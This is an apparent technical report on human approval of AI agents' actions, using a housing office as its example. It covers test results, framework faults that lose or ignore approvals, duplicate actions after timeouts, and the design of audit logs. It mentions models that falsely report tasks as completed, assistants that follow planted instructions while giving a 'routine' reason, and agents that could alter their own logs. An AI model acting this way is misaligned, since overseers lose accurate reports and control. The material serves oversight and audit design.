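Deng and colleagues tested the models in the simulated shop from τ-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent handles customers' orders. They prepared 100 situations in which an action awaited a decision, and ran each model once after an approval and once after a rejection. To see what a model had done, they checked the shop's data rather than the model's own account. No program blocked rejected actions, so it was up to the model not to carry them out.

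| Model | Approved cases completed | Rejected actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Together, the models completed 293 of 300 approved cases and carried out none of the 300 rejected actions. With 100 rejected actions per model, this result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7 per cent for each model, which would be too high for an office that relied on the model alone.

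Some of the unfinished cases were plain mistakes. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled one item and then asked again about another that the customer had already approved. In another, it confused the address in a customer's profile with the address on an order. But one case involved a newly disclosed price difference, so asking again was arguably right. In 3,300 further runs with approvals only, the models left 68 unfinished, or about 2 per cent. Restating exactly what the customer had approved raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150 on a matched set of tasks. The comparison used only 30 tasks, so this could be chance, and the restatement did not clearly help Claude Haiku 5.5.

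#### The software around the model

Much larger losses occurred in agent frameworks, the software that schedules a model's actions and pauses them for approval. In tests of CrewAI, 336 of 672 approved actions never took place after the framework paused and resumed. CrewAI had saved the approval and the business data but lost the instruction to return to the approved step, which was part of a workflow with parallel branches or a routing decision. All 672 rejections took effect. When the researchers repaired the scheduling code in a copy of the framework, all 672 approved actions went through.

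Google's Agent Development Kit lost approvals in a different way. In three tasks, the models proposed two cancellations at once. When the user's two approvals arrived in one reply, the framework carried out only one, in every task and with every model. It carried out both when the approvals arrived separately. In the housing office, u-208 might approve a rent reduction and a new phone number together and find only one saved. Recording a separate decision for each proposal would make the missing change visible.

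The clearest failures to stop after a rejection came from n8n, a product for building automated workflows. Deng and colleagues ran public workflows twice on the same data, answering "approve" once and "reject" once, and intercepted their calls to outside services. Of 59 comparable workflows, four carried out the protected action after a rejection. Three of them never checked the answer before sending a customer a response, queuing a video for production or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote the status "Approved".

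All four workflows passed a check that only looked for an approval step. The faults that Bindschaedler and colleagues introduced into their plans did not include an approval step that ignores the answer it receives, so an office needs to test for that separately. The simplest way is to click "reject" on a test tenant's draft and check the database to see whether the change was saved.

#### Conditions that no longer hold

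An approval can also depend on something outside the record being changed. In four tests of the framework Agno, a user approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another authorised payment then used up the margin above that reserve, but Agno still made the transfer in all four tests. In four further tests, the user sent a new message withdrawing one transfer and approving another, but Agno carried out the old transfer before it processed the message.

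The housing office could have the same problem if it paid for rent reductions from a hardship fund. The fund might run out while u-208's approval was waiting, and the version number of record 4417 would not change, so the commit check would also have to read the fund's balance. A "cancel" button should change the state of the stored proposal immediately, because a chat message may arrive too late.

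*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes a check of this kind and distinguishes an action stopped because evidence is missing from one stopped because the evidence is out of date or doesn't match. The distinction would help the officer, because u-208 can try again later if the fund's balance is unavailable, but the office needs a new decision if the fund is empty. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists several other recent designs that move authorisation closer to the moment of commit. The existence of several such designs suggests that researchers agree on where to put the check, though not yet on what it must include.

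#### How far the rates apply

Deng and colleagues chose situations likely to expose problems, so their percentages do not estimate how often approvals fail in ordinary use. The 672 approved CrewAI runs were repeated variations on 42 proposed actions from 20 customers. A company might encounter the fault never or constantly, depending on how many of its CrewAI workflows use parallel branches or routing.

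For n8n, the researchers selected 100 workflows from an archive of 5,606 public ones, all with approval paths they could interpret. They excluded 41, mostly because the paired runs did not finish. The four failures are 6.8 per cent of the remaining 59, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.7 to 16.2 per cent. That range covers only public workflows, which people may have written as demonstrations and never used. The study is strongest as evidence that particular faults exist and that developers can reproduce and repair them.

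It also shows why an office should keep a list of approved changes that the system has not yet saved. If the rent reduction is still on that list after five minutes, somebody should receive an alert. A commit check would not raise this alert, because it runs only when the system tries to save a change.

### When only part of the work succeeds

The housing office can avoid many partial failures by keeping tenant records and confirmation records in one database. A single transaction can then write both, so after a crash either both exist or neither does. This is impossible if a supplier hosts the tenant records or if the office keeps its log on a separate system.

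#### Recorded but not saved

Suppose the log contains u-208's approval, but the save failed and the rent is still 612.00. An auditor who saw only the approval might conclude that the tenant had been paying 540.00. The system can retry the save under the same identifier, as Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, but it must repeat the commit check each time. If a colleague has since created version 13, the system should stop retrying, record the failure and tell u-208. Otherwise the officer may tell the tenant that the rent has gone down.

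*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system, EffectMatch, which marks an approval as used before the action starts. Retrying after a failure therefore requires new authorization, as with *Agenra*'s one-use permits.

#### Saved but not recorded

In the opposite case, the rent is 540.00 and the log contains no approval. The office could find such cases with a nightly program that checks that every AI-proposed version of a tenant record has a confirmation record. The office should not add an approval afterwards, because the data would look the same if the assistant had bypassed confirmation. Instead, u-208 can review the saved change, and the log can record this as a later review with its true date.

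The system should hold back any work that depends on the change, such as a letter to the tenant, until somebody resolves the case. EffectMatch does this by requiring a stored record of successful completion before the next step can start. A missing record blocks the next step, even if the programs involved have restarted since the save.

#### Saved or not, nobody knows

If the connection fails during a save, the program may receive no response. It could read the record back to check whether the change was saved. For the rent reduction this usually works, and the version check makes a retry safe.

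The same method is much less reliable for a message or a payment. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine models through 25,930 tasks with simulated services that failed in controlled ways. When an action had taken effect but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5 per cent of cases, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still in transit, they produced a duplicate in 56 per cent of cases.

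For example, the assistant sends the tenant an email about the new rent, and the request times out. It searches the "Sent" folder, finds nothing and sends the email again. Then the first request arrives, and the tenant receives two emails. Li proves that checking cannot reliably prevent such duplicates unless the maximum time a request can remain in transit is known. Until the first request takes effect, the program's checks return the same results as they would if the request had been lost, so the program can't choose the right response in both cases.

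Waiting before the check helps if the delay has a short, known limit. In a test where delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited for up to an hour carried out each action exactly once in 84 per cent of cases, and the average task took about 50 minutes. When the software automatically attached an idempotency key, a unique value that lets a server recognise a repeated request, and the services accepted it, the success rate was 94 per cent and tasks took 1.5 minutes. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. Software that assigns one key to each approved proposal avoids both mistakes.

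Models duplicated fewer actions when a service gave them no way to read the result back, because they then usually asked a person instead of trusting an incomplete answer. In 90 per cent of the 1,279 runs in the main experiment that contained a duplicate, the model still reported that it had completed the task. The server should therefore record the outcome of a rent change, and the assistant's closing message should not count as evidence of it.

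#### Reading back the right data

A successful save may also do more than the officer approved. Suppose the housing database automatically creates a letter whenever a rent changes and copies the note into it. If the program reads back record 4417, it finds the approved rent and note but not the letter, which is about to go to the tenant's address with the words "daughter phoned" in it.

EffectMatch compares everything that changed with everything the application approved. With a suitable database, it makes the change inside an open transaction, collects all the resulting writes and cancels the transaction if they differ from the approved list. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 business tasks whose correct results they had worked out in advance. They omitted, duplicated, altered or added changes, and 117 of these runs would have left the wrong result. EffectMatch stopped all 117 and accepted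 every correct run. A simpler system that cancelled changes only after an error message accepted all 117.

The researchers introduced these faults themselves. The method also requires considerable preparation, because somebody has to list the effects of a correct change and identify every table that automatic code might alter. The database version locks those tables until the change is complete, which could delay other staff. If an outside service can't hold a change open, EffectMatch can only inspect the result afterwards. It then classifies the result as matching, different or unknown, and holds back later steps unless the result matches. For the housing office, it may be enough to show the officer a list of the automatic effects of a rent change before approval.

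### Refusing to save without a record

If the log is unavailable, the office must either save changes without evidence or not save them. According to Fruxon's *Approval Auditing*, the Fruxon approval product does not finalise a person's decision or resume the agent's work if it cannot write the log entry for that decision. The request stays pending so that the person can try again. Automatic events, such as the expiry of a request, do not have to wait for the log.

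Fruxon applies the rule to rejections too, which is less clearly a good idea. A rejected rent reduction that stays pending changes nothing by itself, but another authorised person could later approve it. A system could instead block the draft at once and write the entry when the log is available again.

The rule cannot guarantee a complete record either. The system can record the decision before the save, but it can record the outcome only afterwards. If the log fails in between, the rent may have changed with no outcome recorded. A program then has to check record 4417 and add the outcome.

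#### The cost in availability

Strict refusal can make a system unavailable. Vault, HashiCorp's product for storing passwords and other secrets, does not respond to requests if none of its enabled logs can record them. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* explains that attackers could exploit logging failures if Vault ignored them. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* gives an example in which a 390-megabyte log disk fills up and Vault stops serving requests until somebody frees or adds space, even though the main disk is almost empty.

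A second log lets Vault continue working when one log returns an error, because the other can still record the request. But if either log hangs without returning an error, all requests wait, even though the other log is working.

If the housing office's log were unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time, officers would be unable to save AI-proposed changes for nearly nine hours a year. With two such logs, only one of which had to be working, the figure would fall to about 32 seconds, provided that they failed independently and neither could hang the system. Two logs on the same disk would not fail independently, because both would stop working when the disk filled up.

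Microsoft leaves the choice to the administrator. Microsoft's *CREATE SERVER AUDIT* gives three settings for its SQL Server database when the log fails:

| Setting | What happens | When Microsoft recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue (the default) | Work goes on without audit records | Keeping the database running matters more than a complete log |
| Fail operation | Actions that need an audit record fail; others continue | A complete log matters more than full access |
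| Shut down | The whole database server stops | A logging failure could compromise security or integrity |

SQL Server's default audit setting allows unrecorded changes, so an office that wants them refused has to select that option. By default, SQL Server may also wait up to a second before processing audit events, so a crash could lose the most recent ones. Setting the delay to zero makes it deliver them immediately.

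Security standards allow different responses to an audit failure. A US defence guide for SQL Server, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2024), calls for an immediate shutdown unless availability matters more than a complete audit trail. The application's owner decides this, but an official must agree. In the edition reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), the shutdown rule does not apply if the system's documentation gives priority to availability.

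The general NIST control, in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires an alert to designated staff when audit logging fails and lets the organisation choose what else to do. Options range from shutting down to overwriting the oldest records. Overwriting would be a poor choice for confirmations because it destroys earlier evidence. A stricter version, reproduced by the space-security catalogue SPARTA, requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or reduced service unless another log is available.

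A reduced service suits the housing office best. Officers could still read records and prepare drafts, while approved changes were held until the log was available again. The delay would rarely harm a tenant, because an officer can usually save a rent reduction an hour later without affecting the next bill. Officers whose tokens had expired would have to approve their changes again. For an urgent change, such as a repair order for a tenant without heating, the office might allow a named manager to proceed and keep a temporary record elsewhere.

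The office could also make refusals rarer by writing the confirmation record to the tenant database in the same transaction as the rent, then copying it to the separate log. A log failure would then delay the copy without stopping the save. But until the copy arrived, anyone who controlled the tenant database could alter the record along with the rent. The office could limit this risk by refusing new changes once the oldest uncopied record was, say, an hour old.

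## What an audit record of a confirmation should contain

Suppose in November the tenant on record 4417 complains about a letter from the housing office that mentioned the cancer diagnosis. The manager who investigates was not involved in the rent reduction in March. The officer, u-208, no longer remembers the draft, and the supplier has since updated the assistant twice. The manager therefore depends on the log, which should have the fields needed to answer the questions that such an investigation raises.

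### Fields and the questions behind them

| Field | Question the manager can't answer without it |
|---|---|
| Proposal identifier | Which draft does this decision belong to? |
| Action, target record and version | Which record did the assistant propose to change, and in what state? |
| Payload digest and pointer | Did the office save exactly what the officer approved? |
| Assistant, software version and model | Did errors like this begin with an update? |
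| Requester and message | Did a member of staff ask for the change? |
| Rule and its version | Why was one officer's approval enough? |
| Page version and displayed fields | Could the officer see the note? |
| Decision-maker and role | Who decided, and did they have the authority? |
| Authentication method and time | How sure is the office that it was u-208? |
| Decision and its basis | Did a person approve this draft, or did a standing permission or a model let it through? |
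| Time of the decision | Did the approval come before the save? |
| Result and new version | Did the change take effect? |
| Result of reading the data back | Do the saved values match the approved ones, and did anything else change? |
| Program that wrote the entry | Could the assistant have written its own approval? |

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that requires the agent's software version in every entry, so that people can connect a change in behaviour to an update, but makes the model's identifier optional. For an assistant that drafts text, the model matters at least as much as the software version, because a supplier can replace the model without changing the software around it. The log should contain the exact dated identifier, because a general name such as "latest" may later refer to a different model.

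The requester field should point to the message that led to the draft. If u-208 didn't mention the rent in that message, the manager has reason to look for a planted instruction in whatever else the assistant read. A pointer is better than a copy because the message probably also contains the diagnosis.

The log should record how and when the officer authenticated, but never the password or fingerprint data. A login at 08:55 is weaker evidence of who made a decision at 10:03 than a security key and PIN used at the moment of approval, because someone else could have used the officer's unlocked computer in between.

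Sharif warns that an agent that records its own actions could omit or alter entries, and recommends a separate recording program for agents whose identity an outside authority has verified. Under Sharif's format, agents with no verified identity may keep their own logs. A housing office should not follow that part of the format, because it has even less reason to trust the log of an assistant whose identity nobody has checked.

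#### The assistant's stated reason

Assistants often give a reason with a draft, such as "routine correction". The log can record this as what the model claimed at the time, but not as an explanation of why it acted. The model generates the reason as text, just as it generates the draft, and may leave out whatever led to the draft. For example, an assistant that followed a planted instruction could still call the change routine.

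Bernstein's *Approval cards v2*, the documentation of a tool that sends agents' approval requests to people in chat, has a "reasoning" field but defines it more cautiously as the agent's stated intent. Sharif's format can record a digest of the model's reasoning, a confidence score and the number of alternatives the model considered, and presents them as support for explaining decisions. The digest can prove only that a particular text existed, and only if somebody kept the text. In Sharif's example, the agent approves a £500 payment with a confidence of 0.97 after considering two alternatives, but an investigator could not check either number from the log.

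The stated reason is still worth keeping if the officer saw it, because it may have influenced the decision. A field name such as `stated_reason` makes its status clear. The text may repeat the diagnosis, so the office should store it with the payload.

### Five linked events

A system could write all these fields into one row at the end. The agent framework Agno can do something similar by adding an audit row after a paused action is resolved. In the example from Agno's *Write an audit approval after an ephemeral HITL decision*, a script marks every pending action as confirmed and then checks that the log contains one row with the status "approved". The page states that no person takes part and advises developers to authenticate whoever resolves approvals in real use. But the status would be "approved" whether a script or a person had answered.

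A system that writes only a single final row may also leave no record if nobody answers a draft or if it crashes before the end. Even when the row exists, it doesn't prove that the program waited for u-208 before saving the rent, because a program that saved the rent first and filled in "approved" afterwards could produce the same row.

It is better to write an entry at each step and give all of them the same proposal identifier:

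| Event | When the system writes it |
|---|---|
| Proposed | The server stores the draft |
| Shown | The officer's page reports that it has displayed the draft |
| Decided | The server receives an answer, or the time limit passes |
| Executed | The commit check fails, or the save succeeds or fails |
| Verified | A program has read the saved data back |

Missing entries can then reveal problems. An approval with no "executed" entry suggests that the decision was lost, and a save with no "decided" entry suggests that something bypassed confirmation. An Internet-Draft on audit architecture, published through the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, likewise argues that auditing agents requires links between intent, delegation, authorization and execution.

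#### Proving the order

Sharif's first version, from March 2026, let developers write every entry after the action, so a log could follow the format without showing that any check had come first. The August revision requires each entry to state whether the program wrote it before, during or after the action. Entries for refused decisions, and for decisions passed to a person, must come before the action. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the revision also requires an entry before any write to a database and expects a second one afterwards. If the housing office's assistant is not high-risk, a single entry written after the rent reduction would still satisfy the format, so the office should adopt the high-risk rule voluntarily.

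A label such as "before" is only as reliable as the program that writes it, and timestamps can make the order unclear. In Sharif's example, the entry for the £500 payment is labelled "after", but its timestamp is 0.320 seconds past 14:00. The payment took 0.890 seconds and finished at 1.210 seconds, so the timestamp marks the start of the payment. The format allows this because it defines the timestamp as the time of the event. An investigator who has to prove the order needs both that time and the time the program wrote the entry.

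The "decided" entry should itself contain the payload digest, so that the approval points to the payload. In the same example, the agent's decision entry contains the amount, a policy reference and the confidence score, but no payee and no digest of the payment. The later payment entry contains the digest and refers back to the decision, so whoever controlled that later entry could attach a different £500 payment to the same approval.

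Identifiers have to be precise enough to match one decision to one action. Claude Code puts the same tool-call identifier on the decision and the result, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. For Cowork, another Anthropic agent, *Monitoring* lists no such identifier on the decision event. Instead, all the events from one user request share an identifier. If a request led to two calls to the same tool, and the user approved one and rejected the other, an investigator might have to use the order of events to match each decision to its call.

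### Drafts that nobody approved

An audit log should record rejections as well as approvals. Without entries for rejections, an office can't find a workflow that carried out a change after the officer clicked "reject", or calculate a rejection rate. The manager also couldn't see that u-208 had rejected one version of the note before approving a slightly different one. To connect the two versions, each new draft should refer to the one it replaces.

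The log needs separate digests of the original and edited versions of a draft, as in a guarded commit. Telemetry, the usage events that software sends to a monitoring system, can obscure such edits. In Claude Code, the permission step can rewrite a tool's input, so the values in the decision event may differ from those in the result event. By default, neither event contains the inputs, so the telemetry doesn't show the difference.

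An audit record should distinguish expiries from rejections, because nobody judged an expired draft. Claude Code uses the label "user_reject" when a user chooses "No" and "user_abort" when the user dismisses the prompt without answering. Before version 2.1.216, it also used "user_reject" for some interrupted sessions and for prompts that failed for technical reasons. Older logs can therefore contain rejections that no user made, and a company's recorded rejection rate could fall after an update even if its staff behaved the same way.

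GDP Labs' *Agent Approval Log* describes a product log that records approvals, rejections, skips and timeouts as separate outcomes. Its "user" field contains the email address of the person who took the approval action. Nobody takes that action when a request times out, so the office should leave the field blank and record the officer who received the request in a separate field. Otherwise, someone might later read the timeout as that officer's decision.

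People can also answer too late. Bernstein compares the time of each answer with the deadline stored in its log. It records a late approval as a refusal with the reason "expired", even if the chat application still displays the buttons. If u-208 remembers clicking "approve" but the rent never changed, a reader can find the reason in this entry.

### What "approved by user" can hide

The log needs a field that records whether each decision came from a person, a standing permission, a fixed rule or a model, and it should name an approver only when a person decided. For a standing permission, the log should point to the click that created it, and for a model, it should identify the model and its instructions. If the log recorded all four as "approved by user", an office that had switched off nearly every confirmation prompt would appear to have reviewed every change.

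Claude Code's telemetry shows how detailed the labels have to be. Its decision event has six possible sources:

| Source | What happened |
|---|---|
| `config` | Claude Code decided without a prompt, or the prompt failed |
| `hook` | A script that the customer had installed made the decision |
| `user_permanent` | The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again" |
| `user_temporary` | The user chose "Yes" once, or allowed file access for the whole session |
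| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the prompt |
| `user_reject` | The user chose "No" |

In the interactive terminal, Claude Code rightly applies "user_permanent" only to the click that creates the permission and labels later actions under it "config". But Anthropic states that when another program runs Claude Code, later actions keep the label "user_permanent" or "user_temporary". A single click could then produce two hundred entries with a "user" label. Even in the terminal, "user_temporary" covers both approval of one file edit and permission to make edits for the rest of the session.

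The label "config" is also broad. It covers personal rules, company policy, the current permission mode, permissions from earlier in the session and tools that Claude Code treats as safe, and the event does not show which of these applied. None of the six labels is specific to auto mode's classifier. A separate event records changes of permission mode, which can help an investigator infer whether auto mode was on, but it does not record what the classifier decided.

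OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a Codex decision event that records whether an approval came from the configuration or the user. In the configuration it has published for its own use, OpenAI sends approval requests to the automatic reviewer instead of the user. In March 2026, *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026) changed Codex's code to give that reviewer's approvals their own label, "automated_reviewer". The change suggests that earlier logs mixed them with approvals from another source, so an auditor who counts human approvals in Codex logs should check which version of Codex wrote them.

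Even the new label leaves out routine actions inside the sandbox, which, according to OpenAI, the reviewer never examines.

### The rent reduction as a full record

The following record contains the five events for the rent reduction. The identifiers are invented. The office's rules let one officer approve a reduction of up to 100.00 a month.

```
proposal p-7f3a          every entry written by: confirmation-service 2.1

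PROPOSED    2026-03-12 10:02:11 UTC
  requested by     u-208, message m-31
  assistant        tenant-assistant 3.4.1, model example-2026-02-10
  change           update_tenant, record 4417, version 12
  fields           monthly_rent, note
  payload          keyed digest 9c41...e07b, stored at payloads/p-7f3a
  stated reason    stored at payloads/p-7f3a/reason
  rule             rent-changes version 8, rule 2 (one officer)
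  replaces         no earlier draft

SHOWN       2026-03-12 10:02:14 UTC
  to               u-208, session s-552
  page             rent-proposal version 5
  fields           tenant_name, address, monthly_rent, note, stated_reason
  payload          9c41...e07b

DECIDED     2026-03-12 10:03:02 UTC
  decision         approved, no edits
  basis            person
  by               u-208, housing officer
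  authenticated    password and security key, 08:55 UTC, session s-552
  payload          9c41...e07b

EXECUTED    2026-03-12 10:03:02 UTC
  commit check     passed
  result           saved as version 13

VERIFIED    2026-03-12 10:03:05 UTC
  read back        version 13, monthly_rent and note match the payload
  other changes    none found
```

Each entry has only one time, to keep the listing short. A real log would also store the time the program wrote the entry.

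From this record, the manager can tell that the page displayed the note and that u-208 approved the exact payload containing it. The verification step found no letter, so another program probably copied the note into one later. The manager now knows to examine the programs that read record 4417 after 12 March. The audit record doesn't contain the diagnosis or the rent, but somebody with permission can follow the pointer to see them. The digest shows whether the stored payload has changed since the approval.

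The record contains the proposal identifier rather than the proposal token, because anyone who could read the log might try to use a valid token before it expired. The note's digest is keyed so that someone without the key can't test guesses at the note against it. The officer's browser doesn't have the key, so the server checks the browser's ordinary digest and then logs the keyed version. Anthropic takes a similar precaution with Claude Code, which by default leaves a digest of the organisation's settings out of its logs.

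The "shown" entry is the weakest of the five because it depends on a report from the browser, and only the timing gives a hint of whether the officer read the page. The officer had the draft on screen for 48 seconds, long enough to read two figures and a short note. One second would have made careful reading implausible.

### A record that leaves too much out

Compare the full record with this single line about the same change:

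```
2026-03-12T10:03:02Z app-2 tenant-assistant update_tenant 4417
  user=u-208 result=success approval="approved by user"
  reason="routine correction"
```

From this line, the manager can't establish:

- whether the new rent was 540.00 or 450.00, and whether the change included a note
- whether the page displayed the note
- whether u-208 approved this draft or had clicked "always allow" the week before
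- whether the approval came before the save
- how the system knew that the user was u-208
- which model wrote the draft, and which rule allowed one officer to approve it
- whether the officer had rejected an earlier version
- whether "success" means that the database contained the new rent or only that the assistant reported finishing
- whether the officer or the assistant wrote "routine correction"

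The line would still meet a widely used minimum. Control AU-3 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires audit records to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. The line records an update, its time, the server app-2, the assistant as the source, the result, and the officer and tenant record involved.

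AU-3 is general because it has to cover everything from failed logins to deleted files. An extension of the control lets organisations specify additional information, and an office can use the list of fields above to decide what to add for confirmations. Compliance with the basic control is not evidence that an office's confirmation records are adequate.

### How published formats compare

The table compares Sharif's draft with the telemetry of the two coding agents. For Codex, it covers what OpenAI's documentation lists, plus the label added in March 2026.

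| Subject | Agent Audit Trail draft | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact payload | Digest of the tool's inputs | Inputs if the customer turns them on; no digest | Not listed for the decision event |
| Model | Optional | In the event for each model request | In the general event data |
| Rule | Optional reference | Broad source label; optional digest of company settings | Sandbox and approval settings |
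| What the person saw | Optional digest when an agent passes a decision to a person | No field | No field listed |
| Basis of the decision | Optional details of human intervention | Six source labels | User, configuration or automated reviewer |
| Result | Success, failure and other outcomes | Success or failure | Success or failure |

All three formats can record which tool the agent used, whether a decision allowed or blocked the action, and whether the action succeeded. Each also has some way to distinguish a person's involvement from an automatic decision. They differ most in how they handle the payload. Sharif requires digests and forbids raw inputs and outputs, whereas Claude Code can log the inputs themselves but doesn't by default. If a customer turns this on, the result event truncates any value longer than 512 characters. A diagnosis near the end of a long note could therefore be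 missing from the log, with no digest to verify what the full note contained.

Sharif's draft is the most detailed of the three, but it fits ordinary human approval poorly. Its "decision" entries record decisions the agent makes autonomously, and one of the allowed types is "approve", which a reader could easily mistake for a person's approval. The draft records a person when the agent passes a decision on, and it has an optional field for when somebody intervenes in an action or overrides it. If u-208 simply accepted the proposed change, no entry type would exactly describe that. Sharif's draft also recommends identifying the person by a pseudonym or a role. The role "housing officer" would protect u-208's privacy, but if the office had several officers, the manager could not establish who had approved the change. A pseudonym with a separate, restricted list of names would avoid this problem.

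Claude Code's events do not always identify the user. They include an email address when the user has signed in with a Claude account. When a company connects with an API key (a password for software) or through certain cloud providers, the standard events identify only the installation and the session, unless the company adds the user's identity itself. When a team shares a session through a chat channel, Claude works under the organisation's identity, so Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the user fields to identify who requested the work.

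None of the three formats has a field for how the approver authenticated for a particular decision, though Claude Code logs the login method as a separate event. The formats also lack a field for the result of reading the data back after a change, so "success" normally means that the tool reported success. They don't require a record of what the person saw before an ordinary approval.

Bernstein comes closest to filling that last gap. It logs the whole approval card before anyone answers, computes a digest of it and rejects any answer that does not return the same digest. An auditor can later rebuild the card and check that the decision referred to it. The card includes the agent's stated intent, an assessment of the possible damage, instructions for undoing the action and a deadline. For the action itself, however, the documentation lists only the tool's name and a digest of its inputs.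 An officer would see a string of characters instead of the new rent and the note, and would have to rely on the assistant's description, which is not a good enough basis for approval.

#### Status of the standards

Developers can't yet rely on an established standard for these records. *Agent Audit Trail* is a single-author Internet-Draft dated 19 August 2026 that expires in February 2027. The IETF's public tracker listed the Sharif draft of March as an individual submission, with no working stream and no responsible director. The August text gives "Standards Track" as its intended status, but that is the author's aim and doesn't mean the IETF has adopted it.

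The tables of legal and technical requirements in Sharif's draft also need checking against the originals. The draft lists identifying the people who verify a system's results as a general logging duty under the EU AI Act, but in the Act this duty applies to remote biometric identification systems. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems, which is the title of ISO/IEC 5338. ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI system logging and was still a draft in 2025, so an office that wants to follow it should first check whether ISO has published the final text.

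Claude Code and Codex both export their events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logs and measurements, but one records "accept" and "reject" while the other records "approved" and "denied". OpenTelemetry also publishes naming conventions for generative AI, but Claude Code does not use the conventions' names even for details they cover, such as the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes). The editions published in 2025 had names for a tool and for an individual call to it, but none for a person's approval. An office that combines logs from several assistants therefore has to translate their labels itself and should keep the originals, because a careless translation could record a session-wide permission as an individual confirmation.

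Telemetry is also a poor place for the only copy of a confirmation record. Both products leave export off until the customer sets it up, and Codex sends its events in batches in the background, so an action can finish before its log entry arrives. The housing office can send events to a monitoring system to count prompts and find faults, but the program that saves the rent should write the confirmation record itself.

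## How much of the payload to log

The full record of the rent reduction, with its digest and its pointer to a stored payload, follows one of four common designs. The office could log the same approval in any of these forms:

```
FULL PAYLOAD
  u-208 approved p-7f3a, record 4417, version 12
  monthly_rent   612.00 -> 540.00
  note           (empty) -> "reduced after cancer diagnosis, daughter phoned"

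REDACTED PAYLOAD
  u-208 approved p-7f3a, record 4417, version 12
  monthly_rent   612.00 -> 540.00
  note           [REDACTED]

METADATA AND DIGEST
  u-208 approved p-7f3a, record 4417, version 12
  fields         monthly_rent, note
  keyed digest   9c41...e07b

METADATA AND POINTER
  u-208 approved p-7f3a, record 4417, version 12
  fields         monthly_rent, note
  keyed digest   9c41...e07b
  payload        payloads/p-7f3a
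```

Metadata is information about the change, such as its target and the names of its fields.

### Five questions for each design

| Question | Full payload | Redacted payload | Metadata and digest | Metadata and pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved? | u-208 | u-208 | u-208 | u-208 |
| Was the saved change the approved one? | Compare the values | Compare the rent; the note is missing | Compare digests, if the payload survives elsewhere | Compare digests, using the stored copy |
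| What were the old and new values? | In the log | Rent only | Not in the log | In the store, with permission |
| What reason was given? | In the log | Missing | Not in the log | In the store, with permission |
| What does a reader of the log learn about the tenant's health? | The diagnosis | Nothing, if the redaction works | Nothing, if the reader doesn't have the key | Nothing, without access to the store |

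All four designs identify u-208, so an office that only wants to prove who approved a change has no reason to log the diagnosis.

A full log can show whether a note was changed after approval only if it contains both the approved and saved values. If the note is redacted, the log won't show such a change. The office can fix this by adding a digest, but it has to compute the digest before redacting the payload. Otherwise every note would be hashed as "[REDACTED]", and two different notes would produce the same digest.

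A digest is useful at the moment of saving, when the server still has the payload to compare it with. Months later, an auditor can repeat the comparison only if the payload still exists somewhere. Otherwise, the auditor has to trust the log entry recording that the commit check passed.

Metadata can also reveal something about a tenant's health. If the office had a rule called "serious illness reduction", someone reading the log would learn almost as much from its name as from the note. The office should give rules, fields and stored files neutral names.

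### The case for logging everything

With a full log, the manager investigating the November complaint could read the note immediately. If the tenant claimed that u-208 had promised a rent of 520.00, the manager could see what the assistant drafted and whether the officer changed it. If a faulty calculation had produced 23 wrong rents, the office could restore the old values from the log, after checking that nobody had edited those records since.

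Developers would also have the wording they need to find out how the assistant goes wrong, which counts of approvals and rejections can't show.

The best argument for full logging is that the office has to choose what to log before it knows what it will need, and it can't recover text it never kept. Suppose it discovers in November that the assistant has been adding diagnoses to rent notes since March. If it had logged the full text, it could search for the affected tenants. The office can later delete any text it turns out not to need. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that a compressed summary may omit the evidence a person needs to challenge a decision.

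This is a good reason to keep payloads somewhere for a while, but not necessarily in the audit log, where everyone who checks approvals could read them.

### What the record's history already holds

Many databases keep earlier versions of each record. If the housing system stores versions 12 and 13 of record 4417, anyone allowed to see the tenant's history can compare them and find both rents and the note. The log then only has to record that proposal p-7f3a produced version 13. The diagnosis stays under the access rules for tenant records, with no second copy in the log.

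The digest in the log helps an auditor detect tampering with the version history. An administrator who altered version 13 could make the history look consistent, but the altered values would no longer match the digest of the approved payload. To check, the auditor rebuilds the payload from the two versions in the same canonical form, computes its digest and compares it with the logged one.

Before relying on the history, the office should check that it covers every field and keeps old values, because some systems store only the date of the last edit and the name of the editor. The history also contains only what the system saved, so it leaves out rejected drafts and what the assistant wrote before an officer edited it. If u-208 had removed the diagnosis before approving, version 13 would contain the corrected note and no record of the assistant's mistake.

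### The case for logging little

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. The principle also requires the data to be adequate for that purpose, so an office can't use it to justify keeping no evidence of approvals. The GDPR gives health data additional protection.

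The housing office therefore has to consider separately what auditors, developers and anyone undoing a change need from the log. None of them needs it to show every reader the tenant's record number, the diagnosis and the officer's decision.

More people can often read logs than can read the records they describe. The office may let only housing officers open record 4417 but send its logs to developers, security staff and an outside monitoring company. With full logging, all of them could read the note. Shi and DiFranzo point out that rich logs can expose workers' actions, credentials and private records to developers and auditors who don't need them.

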